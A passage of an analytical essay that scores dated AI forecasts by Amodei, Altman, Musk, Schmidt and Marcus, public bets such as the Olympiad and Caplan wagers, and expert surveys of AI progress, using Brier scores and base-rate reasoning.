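Intelligibberish complains that Musk postpones his predicted date for AI overtaking humans by a year every January. That is fair for recent years, and he did much the same with self-driving cars for a decade. Since 2020, though, his date has slipped by only about a year and a half. If AI does overtake the best people at everything in the late 2020s, his 2020 forecast will have been wrong by a few years, which is not bad for such a forecast.

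### Dario Amodei on 90% of code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made dated claims about biological weapons and jobs, but his most debated one is about programming. He made it on 10 March 2025 at a Council on Foreign Relations event, transcribed as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the main design decisions and judge whether the result was secure.

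Amodei's deadline for AI to write 90% of "the code" was therefore 10 September 2025. He gave no probability. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, infers that if his median was four and a half months, he probably saw about a 65% chance of it happening within six. A 65% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.12 if the event happens and 0.42 if it doesn't. His score depends on what "the code" means.

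**All code.** This is the natural reading, since he was talking about programming in general. The Information, a technology news site, read it that way in a column just after the deadline. Nobody measures AI's share of all code, but the available figures are far below 90%. According to AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months*, Google said AI's share of its code was about 25% in late 2024, and Microsoft said its share was roughly 30% in mid-2025. In a survey described in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), 1,149 programmers and their managers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

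The shares are higher now. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes the figure in its title from a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that AI agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to code) on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Pull requests vary hugely in size, so this isn't a share of code, but it shows how fast the use of agents is spreading. On this reading the prediction is already almost 15 months late.

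**Code at Anthropic.** In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied "on many teams" and "not uniformly".

Redwood Research, which drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, concluded that the 90% claim wasn't true of the company as a whole. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged, or accepted into a codebase that other people use. The share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code counted, including scripts that are run once and thrown away. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later confirmed in a footnote that the company's leaders had included scripts and experimental code in their public estimates of 90%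 or more. With scripts included, Amodei's prediction may have come true on time. It was at most about four months late, because Anthropic was giving a figure above 90% by January, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026).

Code that a team merges has normally passed a review, so it is a better measure of useful work. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026. This figure is cautious, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software automatically generated some of the remaining code. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that an amended prospectus for the company's share sale says Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. If the two figures count code in a similar way, Anthropic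 reached 90% between eight and twelve months after the prediction's deadline, or about 14 to 18 months after the prediction was made. Redwood Research, which was sceptical of the prediction, had guessed 9 to 15 months, which was probably also a little optimistic.

Google is further behind. EconoTimes reports that AI generated 50% of Google's new code in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, and that engineers had to approve the code in both cases.

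| Reading of "the code" | AI's share near the deadline | Latest share | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code | Probably under half | Probably about half | Almost 15 months, and not there yet |
| Google's new code, with engineers' approval | 50% | 75% (April 2026) | More than 7 months when last reported |
| Anthropic's merged code | About 50% | Over 90% (September 2026) | About 8 to 12 months |
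| All Anthropic's code, including scripts | Nearer 90% than 50% | Over 90% | 0 to 4 months |

Amodei's prediction is best scored as wrong, because it comes true only if "the code" means code at a single AI company, including throwaway scripts, and that changes the claim. But he was much less wrong than his critics expected. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. Amodei predicted an enormous change just as it was beginning, but was wrong about its speed by a factor of about three.

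Even if AI wrote the full 90% of code, that wouldn't mean it had replaced 90% of the coding people used to do. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers had kept typing as much code as before and Claude had written all the extra, Claude's share would be seven-eighths, or 87.5%, without replacing any human work. In fact, many engineers have stopped typing code altogether. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026, 130 of its research staff gave a median estimate that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

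The claim about "essentially all of the code" is harder to score because of the word "may". By January 2026 AI was writing all of the code for some prominent engineers. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who had submitted 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post written twelve months after the prediction, illustrates how opinion had shifted. Its author had put the prediction in his calendar expecting to laugh at it a year later, but decided that Amodei was wrong only in having been "too facile". Engineers like Cherny aren't typical even of Anthropic, though, where the average share of code written by AI was just over 80% two months later.

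Fortune reports that Amodei made another prediction at Davos in January 2026, saying AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineers' work from start to finish. That range ends in January 2027.

### Amodei's dates for "powerful AI"

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. He means systems as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields, able to do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take weeks or months. He compares this to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

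In 2023 Amodei said that a model which seemed like a generally well-educated human over an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. That is a lower standard than powerful AI, and models have probably met it. His dates for powerful AI are less consistent. In February 2025 he wrote that it would come possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. According to the AI Prophecy Index, another site that grades forecasts, Anthropic told the White House science office to expect such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said two years, three, or maybe four, with "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence". At its longest, that forecast runs to March 2029, and it leaves a 20% to 30% chance that he is wrong.

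A judge should therefore wait before calling the forecast a miss, but the date Anthropic gave the White House looks doubtful. Campbell (2026) reports that, by the company's own measure from September, Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work. A country of geniuses would presumably lead more than that. However, Claude wrote almost none of the company's code two years ago, so the share may soon rise.

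In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is very large for his forecasts, most of which look one to three years ahead.

### Sam Altman on agents and interns

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on his blog that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and that they might "materially change the output of companies". An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps instead of just answering a question.

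AI Forecast Ledger lists this prediction as a miss, which seems right for the part about output but harsh for the part about joining the workforce. Companies started giving programming tasks to agents in 2025, and some would say those agents had joined the workforce. But there is little sign that they materially changed what most companies produced that year. The AI Prophecy Index cites a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They were 19% slower with the tools, although they believed they had been about 20% faster. The same page includes an estimate that AI raised productivity in highly skilled services by only about 0.8% in 2025.

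Altman's prediction was perhaps a year too early for software companies, judging by GitHub's and Anthropic's figures for 2026. In August 2026 he said on a podcast that he avoided using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for his own work and didn't know what would change that.

Altman's other well-known prediction has fared better. In an October 2025 livestream, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

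Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, defined what would count as reaching it, measured its own progress and declared success. The definition may also be easier to meet than people had expected. Six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) described a system that would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries.

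OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. Tasks that take a few days presumably need even more steering.

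Even so, "hit" is a defensible grade. Human interns also work on well-defined tasks and need frequent correction. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in 2026 that for most tasks he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern. He is not neutral, but he is the kind of person who would supervise such an intern. An outside judge with access to OpenAI's systems could have determined whether the company met its goal, and OpenAI could still appoint one for the 2028 goal.

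### Ledgers and the loudest claims

Several websites now collect and grade such claims. AI Forecast Ledger listed 11 forecasts in its 4 September 2026 issue, five of which had settled. The one hit was the forecast that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the site credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The four misses were the claims described above by Hinton, Musk, Amodei (on code) and Altman (on agents). The site's editors publish a grading rule for each claim, archive the evidence and have two AI models, including Grok from Musk's company, check verdicts blind.

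The AI Prophecy Index covers 56 predictions by Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra, who write about AI's long-run effects. It grades them with AI assistance, and some grades are generous. Aschenbrenner predicted that big technology companies would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. The site marks this as confirmed because three cloud businesses together took in more than $270 billion. Much of that money pays for ordinary storage and computing, so the total doesn't show that he was right, though he may well have been.

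A more basic problem with AI Forecast Ledger's score of one in five is how the site selects claims. It says it logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", and those tend to be the ones that go wrong. Suppose company leaders make 100 dated claims, of which 60 are dull, such as that the next model will be cheaper, and 40 are startling. If 80% of the dull claims and 20% of the startling ones come true, the leaders are right 56% of the time. But if journalists report only the startling claims and a ledger collects those, its readers see a hit rate of 20%. Failure also makes a claim more famous. People still quote Hinton on radiologists because he was wrong, and if hospitals had stopped hiring radiologists in 2021, his remark would probably seem obvious by now.

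Five claims are also a very small sample. Someone with an even chance on each of five independent claims would get one or none right about 19% of the time. A low hit rate needn't mean bad judgement, because a forecaster who gave each of the five a 20% chance should expect one hit on average. Altman's "may" could mean 20%, but Hinton's "completely obvious" could not, and Musk's "probably" should mean more than half.

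The list can also change. In mid-August AI Forecast Ledger had 12 forecasts, including one about agents earning revenue in 2026. Three weeks later that forecast was gone. Its removal didn't affect the score, because it was still open, but a hit rate isn't reliable if editors can drop open forecasts. Self-grading has its faults, but the State of AI Report does have a fixed set of 69 predictions, all made before the outcomes were known. Scoring Amodei or Altman fairly would require someone to record every dated claim he makes, including the dull ones, on the day he makes it.

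### Incentives and inside knowledge

Many people discount leaders' forecasts because the forecasters are selling something. Intelligibberish calls the forecasts marketing, since each one generates headlines and attracts investment, and nobody is penalized when it fails. The timing of some announcements fits this view. Altman set the research-intern goal on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money, as TechCrunch reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reports the goal alongside the company's $1.4 trillion plan for compute. Anthropic published its figures on Claude's coding while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Fortune (2026) put at almost $1 trillion. In *Anthropic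 Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion by October. He describes AI that improves itself as its core business plan, so investors who doubt that AI will improve quickly have little reason to buy the shares.

Incentives can't be the whole explanation, though. Hinton's error about radiology was at least as bad as Amodei's, and although he worked part-time for Google in 2016, he wasn't raising money and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Leaders also have something to lose by exaggerating. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's plan for preventing catastrophe depends partly on the public trusting what the company says about the risks. Redwood worries more that Amodei won't admit his mistakes than that he makes bold predictions, and it praises him for making predictions at all.

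Defenders of company leaders usually point out, correctly, that the leaders see systems outsiders don't. That access can be valuable. Anthropic's staff used its Mythos Preview model before its release, and in March 2025 Amodei could see what his engineers were starting to do with a coding agent that was a few weeks old. An outsider who extrapolated from Google's 25% would have expected change at Anthropic to be much slower than it was.

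But an unreleased model shows a leader what AI will be able to do in the coming months, not what it will do in three years or how quickly other companies will adopt it. Amodei's claim did worst on adoption. Inside knowledge also helps the public only if leaders report it carefully. In October 2025 Amodei was describing Anthropic's current code, not forecasting, and he had better access to the facts than almost anyone. He still gave Benioff a figure of 90% when the share of merged code was probably about 50%.

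Redwood Research advises distrusting leaders' offhand remarks, especially convenient ones, and putting more trust in precise statements in technical documents, where more people check the wording. A prospectus also deserves more trust, because investors can sue over false statements in it. This is a good reason to trust the 90% figure for September 2026 more than the one given on stage a year earlier.

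## Bets between optimists and sceptics

Forecasters who make a public bet lose their stake if they are wrong, whereas a bad forecast in an interview usually carries no penalty. A bet also requires an opponent, who has good reason to object to vague wording before agreeing to it. Wired made a similar case in 2002 for Long Bets, a new project to record long-term wagers. People mostly remember the predictions that came true, but a published bet also leaves a record of who lost.

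The odds also reveal something about what the bettors believe. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records how the philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll. MacAskill wins if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. If the probability of that is p, he breaks even on average when

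p × $40,000 = (1 − p) × $10,000

which gives p = 20%. (The shortcut is to divide his stake by the total of both stakes.) The bet makes sense for MacAskill if he thinks the chance is above 20%, and for Moll if he thinks it is below. It doesn't reveal either man's actual forecast, and MacAskill might believe 25% or 90%.

Their terms are more careful than those of most bets about AI, including some of the four best-known ones. The bettors compare each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They count only humans as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

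| Expected faster progress | Expected slower progress | Condition | Stakes | Break-even probability | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Mitchell Kapor | A computer passes a Turing test by 2029 | $10,000 each | 50% | Open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Paul Christiano | AI wins Olympiad gold in 2022–2025 | Reputation | None (they said 16% and 8%) | Yudkowsky won |
| Matthew Barnett | Bryan Caplan | AI gets As on five of six exams by January 2029 | $500 each | 50% | Open, but Caplan expects to lose |
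| Miles Brundage | Gary Marcus | AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 against $2,000 | 91% | Open |

### The Turing test and Caplan's exams

Kapor's bet with Kurzweil was the first on Long Bets. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) predicts that no "machine intelligence" will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if he is right and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he is wrong. In the test, human judges exchange typed messages with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is which. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which require each interview to last two hours so that a chatbot can't pass with a few minutes of small talk.

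The detailed rules have already prevented one false alarm. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made headlines for supposedly passing a Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil posted a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. He deserves credit for not claiming victory when he could have, given how generously he grades his other predictions. In September 2025 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave him an 85% chance of winning.

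Caplan, the economist whose conservative predictions Luu scored at 100%, had won 24 bets in a row when he made one about AI in January 2023. ChatGPT had just got a D on his labour economics midterm. Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, bet that by 30 January 2029 an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can ask another economist to throw out an unfair one. Caplan (2023) argued in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and said he took such base rates very seriously.

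Three months later OpenAI's GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, an A that would have ranked fourth in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an AI had an even chance of an A on each exam, it would get at least five As on six exams about 11% of the time, so he had presumably thought he was very likely to win the bet. He then tried an exam from an all-new course, in case GPT-4 had seen the old one during training. He reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 got the top score.

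Caplan did not concede, but put his remaining chance of winning, through luck, at 10–15%. He is in no hurry, because he already holds Barnett's $500 and inflation reduces the real value of whatever he has to repay. His 95% rule allows for one exception in twenty, so a single lost bet can't refute it. But as one of his readers pointed out, the trouble with using it on AI is that someone who always predicts failure will usually be right but will miss every technology that transforms the world.

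Caplan has also bet that the world won't end. In these bets the optimist pays first, as Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He gave Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky accepted the same terms in 2017. Ignoring interest, the pessimist breaks even if the chance of the world ending is 50%. These bets can only damage a pessimist's record, because nobody would be left to count a win.

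### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly six-problem contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In November 2021 Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI would win gold by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of gold at 8% and the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky gave gold at least a 16% chance, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

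Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money. Christiano proposed that if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. Someone who had trusted them equally would then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. He soon softened this, saying it would also be reasonable to update very little, since neither had thought carefully about the question.

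In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a system that had scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for gold. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, Marcus (2025) reports that both systems got full marks on the first five problems and zero on the sixth, which only six of the 630 human contestants solved completely. Of the 72 contestants who won gold, more than two dozen scored higher than the two systems.

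DeepMind's system, a version of Gemini called Deep Think, worked under the same conditions as the contestants, and the IMO graded its answers. OpenAI ran its own test and hired its own judges, so its result is weaker evidence. A year earlier, DeepMind's previous system scored 28 points, one short of gold, but people had to prepare the questions by hand and it ran over the time limit.

The people following the bet had used several different wordings, and the result did not meet all of them.

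| Wording | Met in July 2025? |
|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest wins gold under its time limits (Christiano's version) | Yes, by DeepMind |
| The technical capability exists by the end of 2025 (Yudkowsky's version) | Yes |
| An open-source AI wins gold with proofs in the formal language Lean (the "IMO Grand Challenge") | No, both systems were closed and wrote ordinary prose |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | No, both scored zero on it |

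Yudkowsky had rejected the open-source requirement from the start. Christiano had also said he would concede the bet if the proofs were in either ordinary or formal language, according to a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet. He confirmed the result, and the market resolved to Yes.

Yudkowsky won fairly, but he had given gold only a 16% chance, so AI Forecast Ledger credits him with a hit for an outcome he thought unlikely. His forecast gets a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's 8% gets 0.85, both far worse than a 50% forecast would have scored. Panels of superforecasters and AI experts had also given gold low odds.

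### What the Olympiad bet tested

The bet grew out of a larger argument about how AI will progress. Yudkowsky expects a sudden leap to overwhelming power, with little economic upheaval beforehand. Christiano expects smoother progress, with AI greatly speeding up the economy before it could end the world. People might hope the Olympiad result would show who was right.

The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly didn't settle their deeper disagreement, and Christiano had said in advance that it wouldn't. They had looked for a question that would test that disagreement and hadn't found one. Christiano had never worked on automated theorem proving and had almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people were investing in the field, so a surprise there wouldn't contradict his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields. But he said that losing would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff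 from 30% to about 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

An improvement from 28 points to 35 in a year looks gradual, but Deep Think looks like a jump compared with the general-purpose models already on the market. The best of those, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged only 13 points on the 2025 problems. Two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, then got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems as Deep Think with an elaborate prompting procedure, though they gave it hints on two. Much of the apparent jump may have come from how people used the models.

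Progress can also be fast without being sudden. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base Google DeepMind's safety plans partly on "approximate continuity", the assumption that AI's general abilities won't jump while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They add that progress could still be extremely fast in calendar time. Christiano's loss is evidence that he underestimated the speed of progress in one field, but it is very little evidence that progress comes in leaps.

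A bet on economic growth would have come closer to the real dispute. Christiano offered a 25% chance that automation would push growth above 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky thinks that is less likely, because he expects the world to end first. But he could win only once the end looked close, which Christiano admitted was unsatisfying.

Lost bets also need careful interpretation because a loss alone doesn't show what the bettor got wrong. Before he bet against Caplan, Barnett had been on the sceptical side. He and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of several AI milestones would happen by the start of 2026, and they paid early. In a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett gave two reasons. His timelines were too long, which is a mistake about AI, and he hadn't noticed that he would lose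 if past trends simply continued, which is a mistake about betting.

### Marcus, Brundage and the ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is probably the best-known critic of the language models behind today's AI. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. AI has to:

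- follow the plot of a new film and know when to laugh
- do much the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
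- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027. Three of the ten require prize-calibre work with little or no human help, and AI must do at least one of those for him to win.

Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Marcus should accept those odds even if he thinks he will probably lose, and according to a note on the bet, readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage only a 17% chance. Both men promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

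Brundage's chances have probably improved since then, because AI has proved several famous conjectures, which could count towards the discovery task. But the judges, whom the two men choose together, will have to decide what "Nobel-caliber" means and how much human help to allow.

### Marcus's yearly predictions

Marcus also publishes predictions outside of bets. He did well in 2024, predicting no GPT-5 that year or only a disappointing one, while many enthusiasts expected a great leap. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025), he rated all seven of his main predictions for 2024 as more or less right. At least one of those ratings is generous, because he had predicted no massive advance and OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, arguably were one. He admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who had valued OpenAI at more than $150 billion, and that AI-generated misinformation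 had done less harm than he feared.

Marcus sorted his 2025 predictions by confidence, which few pundits do, and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. Some were easy, such as that copyright lawsuits would continue and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Another, that there would be no AGI in 2025, contradicted Musk's forecast. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus had offered Musk a bet that he would have won, with an investor putting up most of the money.

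His financial predictions have been less accurate. He thought the valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025, but they kept rising. He then predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, which looks doubtful now that Anthropic's valuation is close to $1 trillion. He was right that AI would become an issue in the 2026 midterm elections.

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) is the largest attempt to grade Marcus. It used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from his blog and check them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. He was right more often than wrong, and did best when he pointed to specific technical faults. The cutoff date matters because his worst prediction had not yet failed by then.

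### "Pure fantasy"

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told the podcast Moonshots that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would likely appear within a year. He reasoned that mathematics needs no real-world data, so an AI can keep practising as long as it has electricity. Marcus and Davis called the forecast "pure fantasy" in their article on the Olympiad. They pointed out that AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance by itself, in 1996.

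By the following May, an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive", though with reservations. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* reports that on 10 July 2026, a week before Schmidt's year ended, a publicly available model proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in about an hour.

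"World-class mathematician" is vague, and someone could argue that it also requires choosing good problems and building theories. Schmidt's prediction should still count as a hit, or very close to one. Marcus's is a clear miss, because "pure fantasy" implies that what happened was almost impossible. If he meant a 2% chance, his Brier score is 0.96.

Marcus was right that the Olympiad medal didn't guarantee that AI could do research. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) makes the same point, noting that Olympiad problems have known answers. But Marcus was wrong to predict that research ability wouldn't come within a year. Many people who expected fast progress were wrong too. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027.

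Marcus has since argued on X that success in mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, doesn't automatically carry over to other fields. Schmidt's reasoning supports much the same conclusion, since he expected AI to succeed first in mathematics and programming because they are unusually easy to practise. The miss is therefore weak evidence about Marcus's older complaint that language models make things up. The biographies and legal briefs in his bet with Brundage are a better test of that.

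## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys also reach researchers who would never publish a dated prediction or bet on one. The main survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and late 2024.

Grace's team surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and contacted about 20,000 people. The response rate was 21% in 2016 (352 people), 17% in 2022 (738) and 15% in 2023 (2,778). More than 1,000 people responded in 2024.

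AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that those response rates, though they sound low, are normal for such a large survey, and notes that another recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. A low rate matters only if the people who reply have different opinions from those who don't. To limit such differences, the team paid respondents and described the topic in its 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". The team still found that women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply and tended to expect human-level AI sooner, so including them in proportion would probably have made the forecast dates slightly earlier.

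A bigger limitation is that the researchers surveyed are experts in building AI, not in forecasting it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

### How the answers become a median year

Most of the scorable questions are about particular AI milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. Respondents estimate when each will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. In 2023 each respondent answered for four of the 39 milestones, so each milestone got about 250 answers.

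The team asks in two ways. Half the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half see three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give a probability for each. The team fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points to show the probability rising over time, then averages everyone's curves. The median year is when the average curve reaches 50%.

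The survey's median date, which comes from averaging the respondents' probabilities, can differ from the middle respondent's own date. Suppose three researchers give a milestone a 60%, 50% and 10% chance of happening by 2040. The middle researcher's median is 2040, but the average probability is only 40%, so the survey's median would be later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the probability curves and combining them both require judgement. Another analyst could make different choices and get a different year from the same answers.

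### How the 2016 milestones turned out

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared experts' median forecasts from 2016 for 32 AI milestones with what had happened. He found that six milestones had come earlier than the experts expected and six were late, and judged their overall view of progress "just right". They had predicted the exact year for poker and for history essays. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% intervals. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

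The table gives some of the milestones, with the medians from 2022 for comparison. The outcomes are Alexander's, except for the last row.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | First happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
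| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Beat the best human Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Prove theorems as hard as those in top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

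Alexander's tally needs some care because all six early milestones had medians of 2026, so in 2023 they could not yet have been late. Of the 11 milestones with medians of 2023 or before, five had happened when he wrote. That is close to the even split that good medians should produce, but three of the five came slightly late, so the experts were a little too optimistic about this group. Of the 15 milestones with medians of 2026, six had already happened, and two more by the end of 2026 would make a majority, so the experts were probably too cautious about that group. The early milestones mostly involved language and programming, and most of the late ones involved games or laundry.

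The forecasts for the late milestones may also look worse than they should. Under the survey's definition, a milestone is feasible once a rich laboratory could reach it within a year, even if none tries. The companies with the most money had little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, so a win might have been feasible well before anyone demonstrated one.

Another grader turned the 2016 answers into probability forecasts, which had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Multiplying all the predicted waits by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29, so there was no sign of a large bias in either direction.

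Readers sometimes dismiss a score like 0.21 on the grounds that random guessing gets 0.25. That's a mistake. A forecaster gets 0.25 by saying 50% every time, which isn't random at all. Somebody who picks probabilities at random between 0% and 100% averages 0.33, and somebody who flips a coin to choose between 0% and 100% averages 0.5. The experts' forecasts were all at 10%, 50% or 90%. Choosing among those three at random gives an average, over events that happen and events that don't, of

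(0.81 + 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.81) / 6 ≈ 0.36

The experts therefore did much better than chance, but only slightly better than someone who answers 50% to every question. Perfectly calibrated forecasts, split equally among those three levels, would average about 0.14.

### Later dates for things that already existed

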